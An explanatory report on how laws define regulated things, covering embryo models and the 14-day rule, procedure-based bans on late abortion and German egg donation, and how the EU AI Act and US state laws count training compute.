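Four of the human models show how the two parts of the rule would have applied if the law had treated the models as embryos and counted days from the start of culture.

| Model | Time in culture | Embryo it resembles | Streak | Does day 14 come before the streak stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned colonies, 2014 | about 2 days | start of the third week | ring-shaped | No |
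| Blastoids, 2023 | 21 days | third week | streak-like structure by day 18 | Yes |
| Michigan model, 2026 | 8 days | 16 to 21 days | concentric structures instead, according to Rambler | No |
| Disc-Gastruloid, 2026 | 7 days, according to China Daily's *Chinese researchers develop world-first human embryo model for organ growth* (2026) | 21 days | groove within 72 hours | No |

A limit of 14 days in culture would stop only blastoids at about the intended stage, because they begin at an early stage and develop at roughly the pace of an embryo. The other models begin with cells that already resemble those of an embryo just before gastrulation, so they skip most of the first two weeks. If they kept growing for 14 days, they would develop well beyond the stage that the Warnock Committee had in mind.

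The primitive-streak test would have covered the disc-Gastruloid and, if a ring counts as a streak, probably the 2014 colonies. The two parts of the rule therefore back each other up to some extent, which Aach and colleagues do not really acknowledge. The Michigan model is the one that might escape both, because it develops too quickly for the 14-day count and may not have a streak that an inspector would recognise.

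The limit could be based on developmental age instead of days in a dish. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) describes the rule broadly in this way, as a limit of 14 days or the equivalent stage of development. This would deal with models that start at a later stage of development, but somebody has to determine which stage is equivalent. Researchers would ideally compare a model with real embryos of the same stage, but the 14-day rule prevents them from growing those embryos, a circularity that Aach and colleagues also mention. According to Rambler, the Michigan team used data from monkey embryos and could place its model only within a range of five days. When some tissues are further developed than others, as in the gastruloids with neural tubes, the structure as a whole does not have a single age.

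### Can a laboratory measure the features themselves?

Aach and colleagues admit that their alternative depends on knowledge that is partly missing. A beating heart would be fairly easy to define, because biologists have mapped the cells and structures that form it. Pain is harder to define, because nobody is sure how much of the adult pain pathway an embryo needs. In an adult, pain signals travel from nerve endings through the spinal cord and the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, to the cortex, but some patients feel pain without the normal pathway. Aach and colleagues also suggest that whether a structure has a recognisably human form is partly a question for sociologists, since people from different cultures may answer it differently.

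A rule could, for example, require that at least two types of nerve cell in the pain pathway be absent or inactive. If one type then appeared by accident, the structure still could not feel pain. A laboratory could check for the cells and record their electrical activity, but it would be inferring the capacity for pain from measurements of tissue. The rule would therefore still use a technical trigger. That trigger would track the capacity for pain more closely than the primitive streak does, because it refers to parts that pain probably requires and does not depend on the order in which they develop.

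Checking it would be more expensive than counting days. Some of the best methods, such as single-cell sequencing, destroy the sample, so a laboratory would have to test one structure and assume that those grown alongside it were similar. That assumption is reasonable when more than 80 per cent of models develop as planned, but not when only 1 per cent do.

A more recent proposal goes back to visible landmarks. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, published in the journal Cell in January 2026, starts from the principle that no model should ever become sentient. It sets an ordinary limit at the closure of the neural tube, or at the appearance of both limb buds and a certain number of somites, which corresponds to about day 28. With stricter oversight, research could continue to the equivalent of day 56, still well before the earliest point at which anyone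 seriously suspects sentience.

An inspector could apply these limits, and because reaching either landmark is enough, a model is less likely to fall outside them. But a model with an open neural tube and no limbs would reach neither landmark, and engineers might produce one deliberately or by accident. The proposal carries this kind of risk but provides a test that works now. That tradeoff seems reasonable while models are so far from sentience, though the landmarks would need regular review as models improve.

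There is also no settled list of features to measure. Aach and colleagues called for an inquiry into this question, and nine years later *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presented yet another framework, by Naomi Moris and colleagues.

### Models outside the British Act

The HFEA says embryo models "are not human embryos in the current law", so nobody needs its licence to make one, and neither part of the 14-day rule applies. The cloning litigation showed that the regulator's view does not bind a court, but researchers have relied on it.

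Since 2024, a voluntary code has partly filled the gap in the law. Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, wrote it with the Progress Educational Trust. The code provides for a committee to review proposed experiments and a register to record them. In July 2025, the health minister was asked what the government had concluded about regulating embryo models. Merron (2025), in *Human Embryo Experiments*, replied that it had made "no formal assessment".

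The HFEA also says that the law does not allow anyone to use embryo models to treat patients. This is hard to derive from the 1990 Act alone, because the HFEA itself reads the Act's rule on permitted embryos as not covering models. Other rules on medical treatment may well prevent such use, but the law is uncertain enough that the Nuffield Council wants an explicit ban.

*Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a 2024 report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, proposes that the Act should say that models and embryos are legally distinct, and should prohibit the transfer of a human model into the reproductive tract of a person or an animal. It also calls for legal powers to set up a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme in which researchers work under supervision while the regulator finds out which models need regulating. The transfer ban is the most robust of these proposals because it depends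 on what someone does with a model and applies however the laboratory made it.

For research in the dish, the Council did not think that anyone could yet draw a reliable upper limit. It proposed adding an interim one to the voluntary code, which would rule out:

- models that have the capacity for pain or awareness
- work intended to explore whether gestation outside the body is feasible
- models of late-stage embryos with genetic changes that prevent pain or awareness

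The last item rules out an approach that a limit based on pain alone would allow. Aach and colleagues had suggested engineering stem cells so that a model could not develop a cell type needed for a morally significant feature, but would otherwise closely follow an embryo. If the law aims only to prevent pain, a researcher who does this has complied with it in substance. The Council's threshold implies that people would object to an advanced human model even if it could feel nothing, so preventing pain cannot be the only aim. Its ban on exploring gestation depends on intention, which is hard to prove, and not on any stage of development.

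None of this had become law by mid-2026. In a briefing that June, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was still asking the government to amend the Act, and it warned that without reform the field risked disproportionate legal action. It had also planned a final report on the 14-day rule for embryos that autumn. Its *Public dialogue*, updated on 3 December, still presented the future of the rule as an open question.

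### International guidelines and the Australian definition

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence research worldwide, has taken three approaches in nine years. Aach and colleagues report that in 2016 it recommended applying the 14-day rule to embryo-like structures that might have the potential to become a human organism. In 2021 it divided models into two classes. Integrated models, which had both embryonic and supporting tissues, needed strict review. The Progress Educational Trust's *Are human embryo models embryos* explains that non-integrated models had no reasonable prospect of developing far in a uterus. These often only had to be reported to the oversight body.

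The distinction between integrated and non-integrated models did not track complexity very well. It depended on which tissues a model contained, but people worried about how far the model developed. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Complexity without ethics why integration matters for embryo models*, the British code's criticism was that some supposedly non-integrated models had developed complex and advanced features. A gastruloid with a neural tube but no placenta is one example.

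In 2025 the Society abandoned the two classes. Every three-dimensional human model now needs a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. The guidelines prohibit transferring a model to a human or animal uterus or growing one in the laboratory until it might be viable. They set no common limit in days. Researchers cannot easily avoid these rules by changing their method, but they have less certainty, since two committees may choose different endpoints for similar experiments. The guidelines bind nobody unless a funder, a journal or a national law adopts them.

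Australia's Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 covers embryos created by fertilisation. It also covers any entity with a human genome that begins organised development through another process, if it has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. In 2021 a team led by researchers at Monash University reprogrammed adult skin cells into structures resembling a week-old embryo, which they called iBlastoids, without using an egg, sperm or embryo. The Embryo Research Licensing Committee nevertheless classed iBlastoids as embryos under the Act.

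The definition covered a method that did not exist in 2002, as its drafters presumably intended. However, it still uses the streak to measure a structure's potential, and this test is awkward to apply. The obvious way to find out whether a structure can reach the streak stage is to grow it that far, but the committee has to decide whether to allow that.

Classifying the models as embryos made them subject to all of embryo law. Researchers needed a licence to make them, had to meet consent rules designed for embryos, and could not grow them past day 14. The licensing rules also require the committee to limit the number of embryos to what a project needs. That rule is sensible for donated embryos but suits models badly, because one of their main attractions is that a laboratory can make them in large numbers, for example to test how drugs affect early pregnancy.

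The Nuffield Council says in a briefing that the Australian interpretation has "effectively halted" research on embryo models there. The briefing argues against copying the Australian approach and gives no figures for projects lost or moved abroad. The licensing rules probably caused some slowdown, but its size is uncertain. Much of the burden on researchers came from the duties attached to the definition, and Parliament could in principle have set lighter duties for models.

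### Would 28 days be better?

The HFEA has recommended extending the limit for embryos to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters want to study the third and fourth weeks, when some miscarriages and birth defects begin. A 28-day limit would work for natural embryos as the 14-day limit does, since they go through the same stages at roughly the same pace. But it would need a different justification, because the neural tube closes at about day 28 and the limit would no longer come before the nervous system starts to form. Supporters could reply that an embryo cannot feel pain until much later, at around 20 weeks of pregnancy by an estimate that Aach and colleagues cite.

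For models, a limit of 28 days in culture would be even looser than one of 14, because a disc-Gastruloid needs only a week to resemble a 21-day embryo. A limit based on the equivalent stage of embryo development would avoid that problem, but it is hard to assign an age to a structure whose parts develop at different speeds. If the law does not treat models as embryos, the limit will not apply to them, whichever number Parliament chooses.

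The Netherlands has kept the 14-day limit for now. Its Health Council had recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research should we re-draw the line*. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, which the law had forbidden. Scientists may still keep these embryos for no more than 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

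## Bans on a named procedure: late abortion in the US and frozen eggs in Germany

When a law bans a medical procedure by describing its steps, a doctor who changes one step may be acting lawfully, even though the outcome is the same. Some US hospitals did this after Congress banned one method of late abortion in 2003. In Germany, where egg donation is a crime, a group of doctors gave patients' leftover eggs to other women. The doctors argued that the ban no longer applied because sperm had already entered these eggs. A Bavarian court rejected this argument in 2020.

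### Nebraska's ban

Doctors perform most second-trimester abortions by dilation and evacuation, or D&E. They widen the cervix and remove the fetus, usually in parts. In a rarer variant, called intact D&E or D&X, the doctor delivers most of the fetus whole and then collapses the skull so that the head can pass. Legislators called this variant "partial-birth abortion", a term that doctors who perform abortions do not use, according to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Gonzales v. Carhart*. It gives estimates ranging from 640 to 5,000 intact D&Es a year.

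Nebraska made using the method a felony, and any doctor convicted of it automatically lost their licence. LeRoy Carhart, a doctor in the state, challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000). One reason was that the law had no exception to protect the woman's health. The other was its wording, which covered "intentionally delivering into the vagina a living unborn child, or a substantial portion thereof", in order to perform a procedure that the doctor knew would kill it.

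In an ordinary D&E, the most common method, the doctor often pulls an arm or a leg into the vagina while the fetus is still alive. A limb could count as "a substantial portion", so doctors who used this method would have risked prosecution. The majority held that this placed too heavy a burden on the right to an abortion, which the Court recognised at the time.

Nebraska's attorney general tried to save the law by arguing that "substantial portion" meant the body up to the head. The Court rejected this reading because it did not match the law's wording. He wanted judges to narrow the wording to fit the law's purpose, the reverse of what the British government later obtained in the Quintavalle case.

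### The federal ban

Congress responded with the *Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act of 2003*, which describes one sequence of acts. A doctor commits the offence only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The doctor deliberately delivers a living fetus through the vagina.
2. The delivery reaches a set point. If the head comes first, the whole head must be outside the woman's body. If the feet come first, part of the trunk past the navel must be outside.
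3. The doctor makes the delivery in order to carry out a further act that he or she knows will kill the fetus.
4. The doctor then carries out that act, and it kills the fetus. Completing the delivery does not count as such an act.

The Act replaced the phrase "substantial portion" with a specific point on the body. Like Nebraska's law, it had an exception to save the woman's life but none to protect her health. Three federal district courts blocked the Act and appeals courts upheld all three rulings, according to *Supreme Court Upholds Federal Abortion Ban* by the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. On 18 April 2007 the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four in *Gonzales v. Carhart*. Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in the Nebraska case, wrote the majority opinion.

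Each of the Act's precise conditions also gives doctors a way to stay outside it. A doctor who removes the fetus in parts does not deliver it to the set point. If the fetus emerges further than planned, the doctor has not deliberately delivered it that far. The Guttmacher Institute notes that, under the ruling, the penalty applies only to a doctor who intended to use the banned method from the start. A doctor who stops the fetal heart with an injection before the operation does not deliver a living fetus, so the rest of the operation can go ahead as before.

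The majority itself pointed out the last of these alternatives, saying that if a patient really needed the intact method, an injection that killed the fetus first would probably make the procedure lawful. Doctors disagreed about whether the banned method was ever safer, and the majority reasoned that a ban without a health exception could stand as long as other methods remained available. It upheld the Act partly because the Act left these alternatives legal, so the gap was not an oversight.

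An injection defeats the Act's purpose only if that purpose was to prevent late abortion in general. In the Act's first finding, Congress condemns killing a living fetus that is already partly outside the woman's body. If Congress wanted to prevent only that, a doctor who gives the injection first has done what it wanted. The Act does little to prevent late abortions overall. Justice Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that the law would not save a single fetus because it banned only a method.

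### What hospitals changed

The most direct evidence comes from Massachusetts. Haddad, Yanow and colleagues (2009), in *Changes in abortion provider practices*, telephoned a key informant at every facility in the state that performed second-trimester abortions. They found these changes after the 2007 ruling:

- Five hospital practices had started giving injections to end the life of the fetus before later second-trimester D&Es.
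- One site had stopped performing D&Es unless there was a medical reason concerning the woman or the fetus.
- Another site was performing far fewer procedures.
- Costs had risen at three facilities, and there were fewer opportunities for training.

Haddad and colleagues concluded that law and policy, rather than new scientific evidence, led to the changes. The injections are thus a clear example of people altering a procedure because of a statutory definition. But the study was a pilot in one state, and it counted changes at facilities rather than abortions. It cannot show whether women turned away by one hospital went to another.

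Few providers had used the banned method before the Act, according to *Clinical Responses to the “Partial Birth” Abortion Ban* (2008), a conference paper on the same Massachusetts research. Most of the hospitals that introduced injections were probably protecting operations that were legal without them. During an ordinary D&E, a doctor cannot always control how much of the fetus emerges in one piece. The Act excuses an accident, but a prosecutor might not believe that it was one, and giving an injection first makes the doctor's intention irrelevant.

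So a narrow ban still affected people it did not cover, because violating it carried a criminal penalty. Jones and Weitz (2009), in *Legal Barriers to Second-Trimester Abortion Provision and Public Health Consequences*, describe the same reaction across the country. They say that such bans and rules on clinic facilities led doctors to change their methods or to stop performing abortions as late in pregnancy as they had before. Tracy Weitz also worked on the Massachusetts survey, so the two papers are not fully independent.

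### When a German egg becomes an embryo

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, the *Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen* (1990), makes several misuses of fertility treatment punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine. One offence is undertaking to fertilise an egg artificially for any purpose other than making the woman it came from pregnant. Legislators wanted to prevent what they called split motherhood, in which one woman is the genetic mother and another gives birth, because they feared it would harm the child's emotional development.

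The Act counts a fertilised egg as an embryo from the moment of "nuclear fusion". BayObLG's *Strafbare missbräuchliche Anwendung von Fortpflanzungstechniken* (2020), the Bavarian Supreme Court ruling that later decided the matter, describes the process. Within 8 to 12 hours after a sperm enters the egg or a doctor injects one, the egg contains two pronuclei, small bodies that hold the father's and the mother's chromosomes separately. About 18 to 24 hours after the sperm entered, their membranes dissolve and the two sets of chromosomes unite. Two nuclei do not literally fuse, and the court acknowledged that the legal term is scientifically imprecise.

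German clinics usually freeze spare eggs at the two-pronuclei stage, in case the patient needs another attempt or wants another child. Freezing stops development until the clinic thaws the egg. The Act gives clinics a reason to freeze at this stage, since it is also an offence to fertilise more eggs than the woman is due to receive in one cycle. A clinic that stops before the chromosomes unite can say it has not completed any surplus fertilisations.

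Some patients never use their frozen eggs, and other couples would like to have them. Whether a doctor may pass the eggs on depends on how far the eggs have developed.

| State of the egg | Time since sperm entered | Transfer to another woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unfertilised | No sperm has entered | An offence |
| Two pronuclei | Up to about 18 to 24 hours, not counting time in the freezer | Disputed; thawing it for this purpose is an offence according to the BayObLG |
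| Embryo | From about 18 to 24 hours | Generally no offence if the clinic created the embryo for the first woman's own treatment and the donors agree |

Embryo donation leads to split motherhood, as egg donation does, but legislators left it unpunished because the embryo might otherwise die. In their view, human life begins when the chromosomes unite, so a few hours in an incubator can determine whether a donation is a crime.

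### The donation network and the trial

In August 2013 a group that included fertility doctors founded the Netzwerk Embryonenspende (Embryo Donation Network), a non-profit association in the Bavarian town of Dillingen. The network asked couples who had finished treatment to release their frozen cells, and it found childless couples to receive them. Between February 2014 and October 2015, two of its doctors carried out 33 transfers. Prosecutors charged both doctors and accused a third member of assisting them.

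The district court in Dillingen acquitted all three in March 2018, and the regional court in Augsburg rejected the prosecution's appeal that December. The Augsburg judges found that in 16 of the 33 cases the clinics had frozen five-day-old embryos, which the doctors were free to donate. In the other 17, nobody could establish the stage because the clinics' lists contained only code numbers. The doctors said it was "very likely" that some of these cells had been at the two-pronuclei stage, but the court gave them the benefit of the doubt and assumed that the cells were embryos.

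On 4 November 2020, the BayObLG upheld 16 acquittals, overturned the other 17 and sent those cases back to Augsburg for a new trial. Commentators have sometimes wrongly called the ruling a conviction.

### Can a doctor fertilise an egg that already contains sperm?

The defence argued that a doctor cannot fertilise an egg that sperm has entered, because that egg is already fertilised.

The BayObLG replied that an egg can also be partway through fertilisation. Other sections of the Act treat fertilisation as a process. One refers to the period from the sperm's entry until fertilisation is "completed by nuclear fusion", and others describe the sperm's entry without using the word fertilisation. On this reading, anyone who helps the process along before it ends is fertilising the egg, including a doctor who thaws the egg and lets it develop.

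The defence also relied on the doctors' intentions. When they added the sperm, they were treating the woman who had produced the egg, which is legal, and they only later decided to donate it. The court held that the intention at the time of each act counts. Freezing had halted development completely, so thawing was a new act with a new purpose.

The missing records did not help the defence either. The Act punishes anyone who "undertakes" fertilisation, which in German criminal law includes attempts, even those that cannot succeed. A doctor who thawed an embryo while accepting that it might still be at the two-pronuclei stage had therefore attempted the offence. The new trial would have to establish what the doctors had believed about the cells.

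The Augsburg judges had thought the Act needed a modern reading because Parliament could not have known about freezing at this stage in 1990. The BayObLG showed that Parliament had known, since the government's explanation of the bill mentioned that a clinic could interrupt fertilisation by freezing an egg after the pronuclei had formed and complete it by thawing. Parliament had chosen to protect only embryos, so this dispute, unlike the British cloning gap, did not arise from a technique developed after the law was passed.

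### How convincing is the ruling?

The court's account of the process is persuasive as a reading of the whole Act, but less so as a description of what an ordinary reader would understand by fertilising an egg. This matters because German courts may not extend a criminal law beyond the possible meaning of its words. The BayObLG held that it had stayed within that limit and said that, as far as it could see, only one author took the opposite view.

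Engelbert (2022), in *Die kriminalstrafrechtliche Sanktionierung der Eizellspende*, describes a much more divided field. She cites several scholars, some of whom had published before 2020, who think the ruling went beyond the statute's wording or resolved a real doubt against the accused. Engelbert sees no good reason to punish one kind of donation and permit the other, since sperm has entered the egg in both cases and the clinic has only stopped the process at different times. The court answered that Parliament had seen a conflict between protecting life and preventing split motherhood only where an embryo already existed. This explains where Parliament drew the line, but it will not satisfy anyone who doubts that life begins when the embryo comes into existence.

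The three parties that formed a German government in 2021 seem to have shared the critics' view. In their coalition agreement, they promised to clarify that donation at the two-pronuclei stage is legal.

German law excuses a mistake about the law if the person could not have avoided it, so it also mattered whether the doctors could have known that they were breaking the law. They had asked various state and federal authorities, received no binding answer, and then relied on a law professor's opinion. But the professor had joined the network in August 2013, and the BayObLG told the new trial court to examine whether her advice after that date was still impartial. The trial court also had to establish whether the doctors had heard about a May 2014 workshop at which experts had argued over this issue.

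### Broad or narrow wording

Nebraska lost its law because the broad wording also covered a common method of abortion that the constitution then protected. The Supreme Court ended that protection in 2022, so the same wording would no longer fail on that ground. Congress wrote a narrower ban, which survived, but doctors could easily comply with it and still perform the operation. The risks of broad and narrow wording both depend on which other methods are similar to the one being banned. Narrow wording does little to undermine a ban's purpose if the legislature really finds the remaining methods more acceptable than the banned one.

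The German offence covers every step from the entry of the sperm to the union of the chromosomes, including failed attempts, which leaves doctors little room to avoid it during those hours. But a doctor who donates the same cells a day later commits no offence. Doctors who wanted to stay within the law had to know exactly when the process ended and keep records of it.

Deliberate avoidance is much clearer in the American case. Hospitals added a step so that one element of the offence would be missing. They could rely on the Supreme Court's remark, and nobody seriously disputed that this was lawful. If Congress cared only about the method, even this was ordinary compliance. The German case was mainly a dispute about what the law meant. The doctors had frozen the eggs for their own patients and decided to donate them afterwards, so they had not chosen the stage at which they froze the eggs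 to get around the ban on egg donation.

Freezing at that stage may still have been a way around the separate limit on surplus fertilisations. The prosecution argued that the doctors had broken this limit too, but the BayObLG could not rule on that argument because the charges did not cover it. If fertilisation begins when the sperm enters, as the court held, the routine practice of German clinics is harder to defend.

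## Compute thresholds in AI law: what is counted and why

The Bavarian judges had to decide when fertilisation begins and ends because a criminal charge depended on it. A law that counts the arithmetic used in training raises a similar question about when training begins and ends. A developer may generate some of its own training data, copy skills from an older model into the new one, and keep adjusting the new model for months after release. Whether the model crosses the legal threshold can depend on which of these steps count.

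### The current lines

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, multi-task models that other firms build into their products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks that only the most advanced models pose. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the text as consolidated that day, still gives the same figure, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

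A provider (the firm that puts a model on the market under its own name) can contest the presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and it may argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures do not qualify a model for an exemption because, in the Commission's view, the model still poses the risks that the measures address. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

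The guidelines add two thresholds that are not in the Act. Under one of them, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. The draft guidelines set this threshold at 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23.

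Under the other added threshold, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Neither threshold binds a court, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

California and New York have set their compute thresholds ten times higher than the EU's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had its own definitions, including one for models distilled from a larger model, but amendments agreed with the governor largely adopted California's approach.

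Both states took the 10^26 figure from earlier attempts to regulate AI. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

| Law | Line | What counts towards it | What follows | Status |
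|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Compute that directly updates the model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative compute | Also notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
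| EU guidelines, modified model | One third of the original's compute | Compute used for the modification | A provider's duties, limited to the modification | As above |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original training run and later modifications | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers also a published safety framework | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Largely as in California | Safety framework and incident reports from large developers | From January 2027 |
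| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Compute used in training, not defined further | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Training run, with a separate line for fine-tuning | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |

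### What counts towards the total

The AI Act gives little detail on how to count computation. Its preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, includes in the total any computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". One of its examples is the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model.

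The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and listed some inclusions and exceptions. California's much shorter statute counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

| Work | Towards the EU's 10^25 | Towards California's 10^26 |
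|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the model count, and generating the practice answers probably does too | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
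| An earlier model whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Counts |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring system scores the attempts, and training favours the better ones. The EU guidelines have no separate rule for this. The arithmetic that adjusts the model clearly counts, because the Commission includes anything that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. The attempts are text that a model generates for training, so they seem to fall under the rule on private synthetic data. That rule also covers discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must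 count the arithmetic for all 100. The reward model that does the scoring in some systems is a separate model, and training it does not count.

The compute used to train an earlier model counts toward a new model's total when the earlier model's parameters carry over. This happens when a developer starts training from an existing model instead of from random numbers, or merges several models by combining their parameters. In distillation, the developer trains a new model on an old model's outputs, so no parameters carry over. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs if they stay private, but not the compute used to train the old model.

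This exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, since the parent's training clearly contributes to the new model's capabilities. It makes practical sense when the parent belongs to another firm, because the developer may not know how much compute that firm used. But the exception also covers a developer that distils its own larger model and knows the figure exactly.

Providers also need two different totals. For the 10^23 threshold, which is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data. For the 10^25 threshold, used to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, so the same model's total could be higher.

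The end of the counting period is less certain. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life, and tells providers to keep monitoring the total throughout. A model that was below 10^25 FLOP at release can therefore cross the threshold a year later. A provider could dispute this because the preamble refers to work "prior to deployment", but it could not be sure of winning, since the preamble lists what the total "includes" without calling the list complete.

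### When another firm modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a developer that improves its own model never creates a new one, however much compute it adds. Orrick stresses that the one-third threshold applies only to other firms, which the Commission calls downstream modifiers. If such a firm does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

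The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Training on a million extra documents, for example, takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic if the model has ten times as many parameters. SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount, treating a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are similar for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but as models grew, smaller modifications would have been enough to reach the fixed one.

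The European Commission acknowledges that few firms modifying existing models currently reach the one-third compute threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. Most ordinary fine-tuning stays far below it, as intended. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let firms build on existing models without excessive regulation.

A modified model can exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without the firm that modified it becoming a provider under the one-third test. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, including the original training compute, as the guidelines require. But the second firm has used only 30 per cent of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the one-third test, and the first firm did not make the modification. This can occur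 only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Since the one-third test is indicative, the Commission could still treat the second firm as a provider if the modification had changed the model significantly.

### Working out the compute of one model

For most large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

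C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, counted again each time the model goes through them. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change, which gives the factor of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should count only those.

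Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The German trade magazine article *Neu* attributes the same figure to RTR, the Austrian regulator. It can be placed against each line as follows:

- It is about 380 times the 10^23 line for general-purpose models.
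- It is almost four times the EU's line for systemic risk.
- It is 38 per cent of the line in California and New York, so neither state's law would cover it on this estimate. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.
- Another firm would become a provider of a modified version under the EU guidelines after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on it.

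The formula also shows how much compute the EU leaves out by excluding a parent model's training. Generating a token takes only the first two of the six operations. If a developer had this model write a trillion tokens to train a smaller one, that would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the smaller model's total. Training the parent took nearly fifty times as much.

A small model can use more training compute than a larger one, because compute depends as much on the number of training tokens as on the number of parameters. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a model with 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so it used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold for general-purpose models.

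A provider can instead calculate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format common in training. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer does not lower its total by switching to faster, less precise arithmetic.

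Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B would still be well above 10^25 FLOP with that margin of error, but a model whose provider honestly estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could be at the threshold. Although the statute gives an exact figure, careful engineers could disagree about whether a model near it has crossed.

### The case for counting compute

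Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper sets out much of the case for these thresholds, recommend using compute as a first filter, then using other evidence to decide what precautions each model needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports the same approach. On this view, a threshold works if it catches most of the models worth examining and not too many others, even if it measures danger badly.

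*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, adds that a developer can easily change a method or a label, but using less compute to stay below a threshold usually makes the model less capable. The fertilisation requirement in British embryo law had no such protection against avoidance. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without the law mentioning them.

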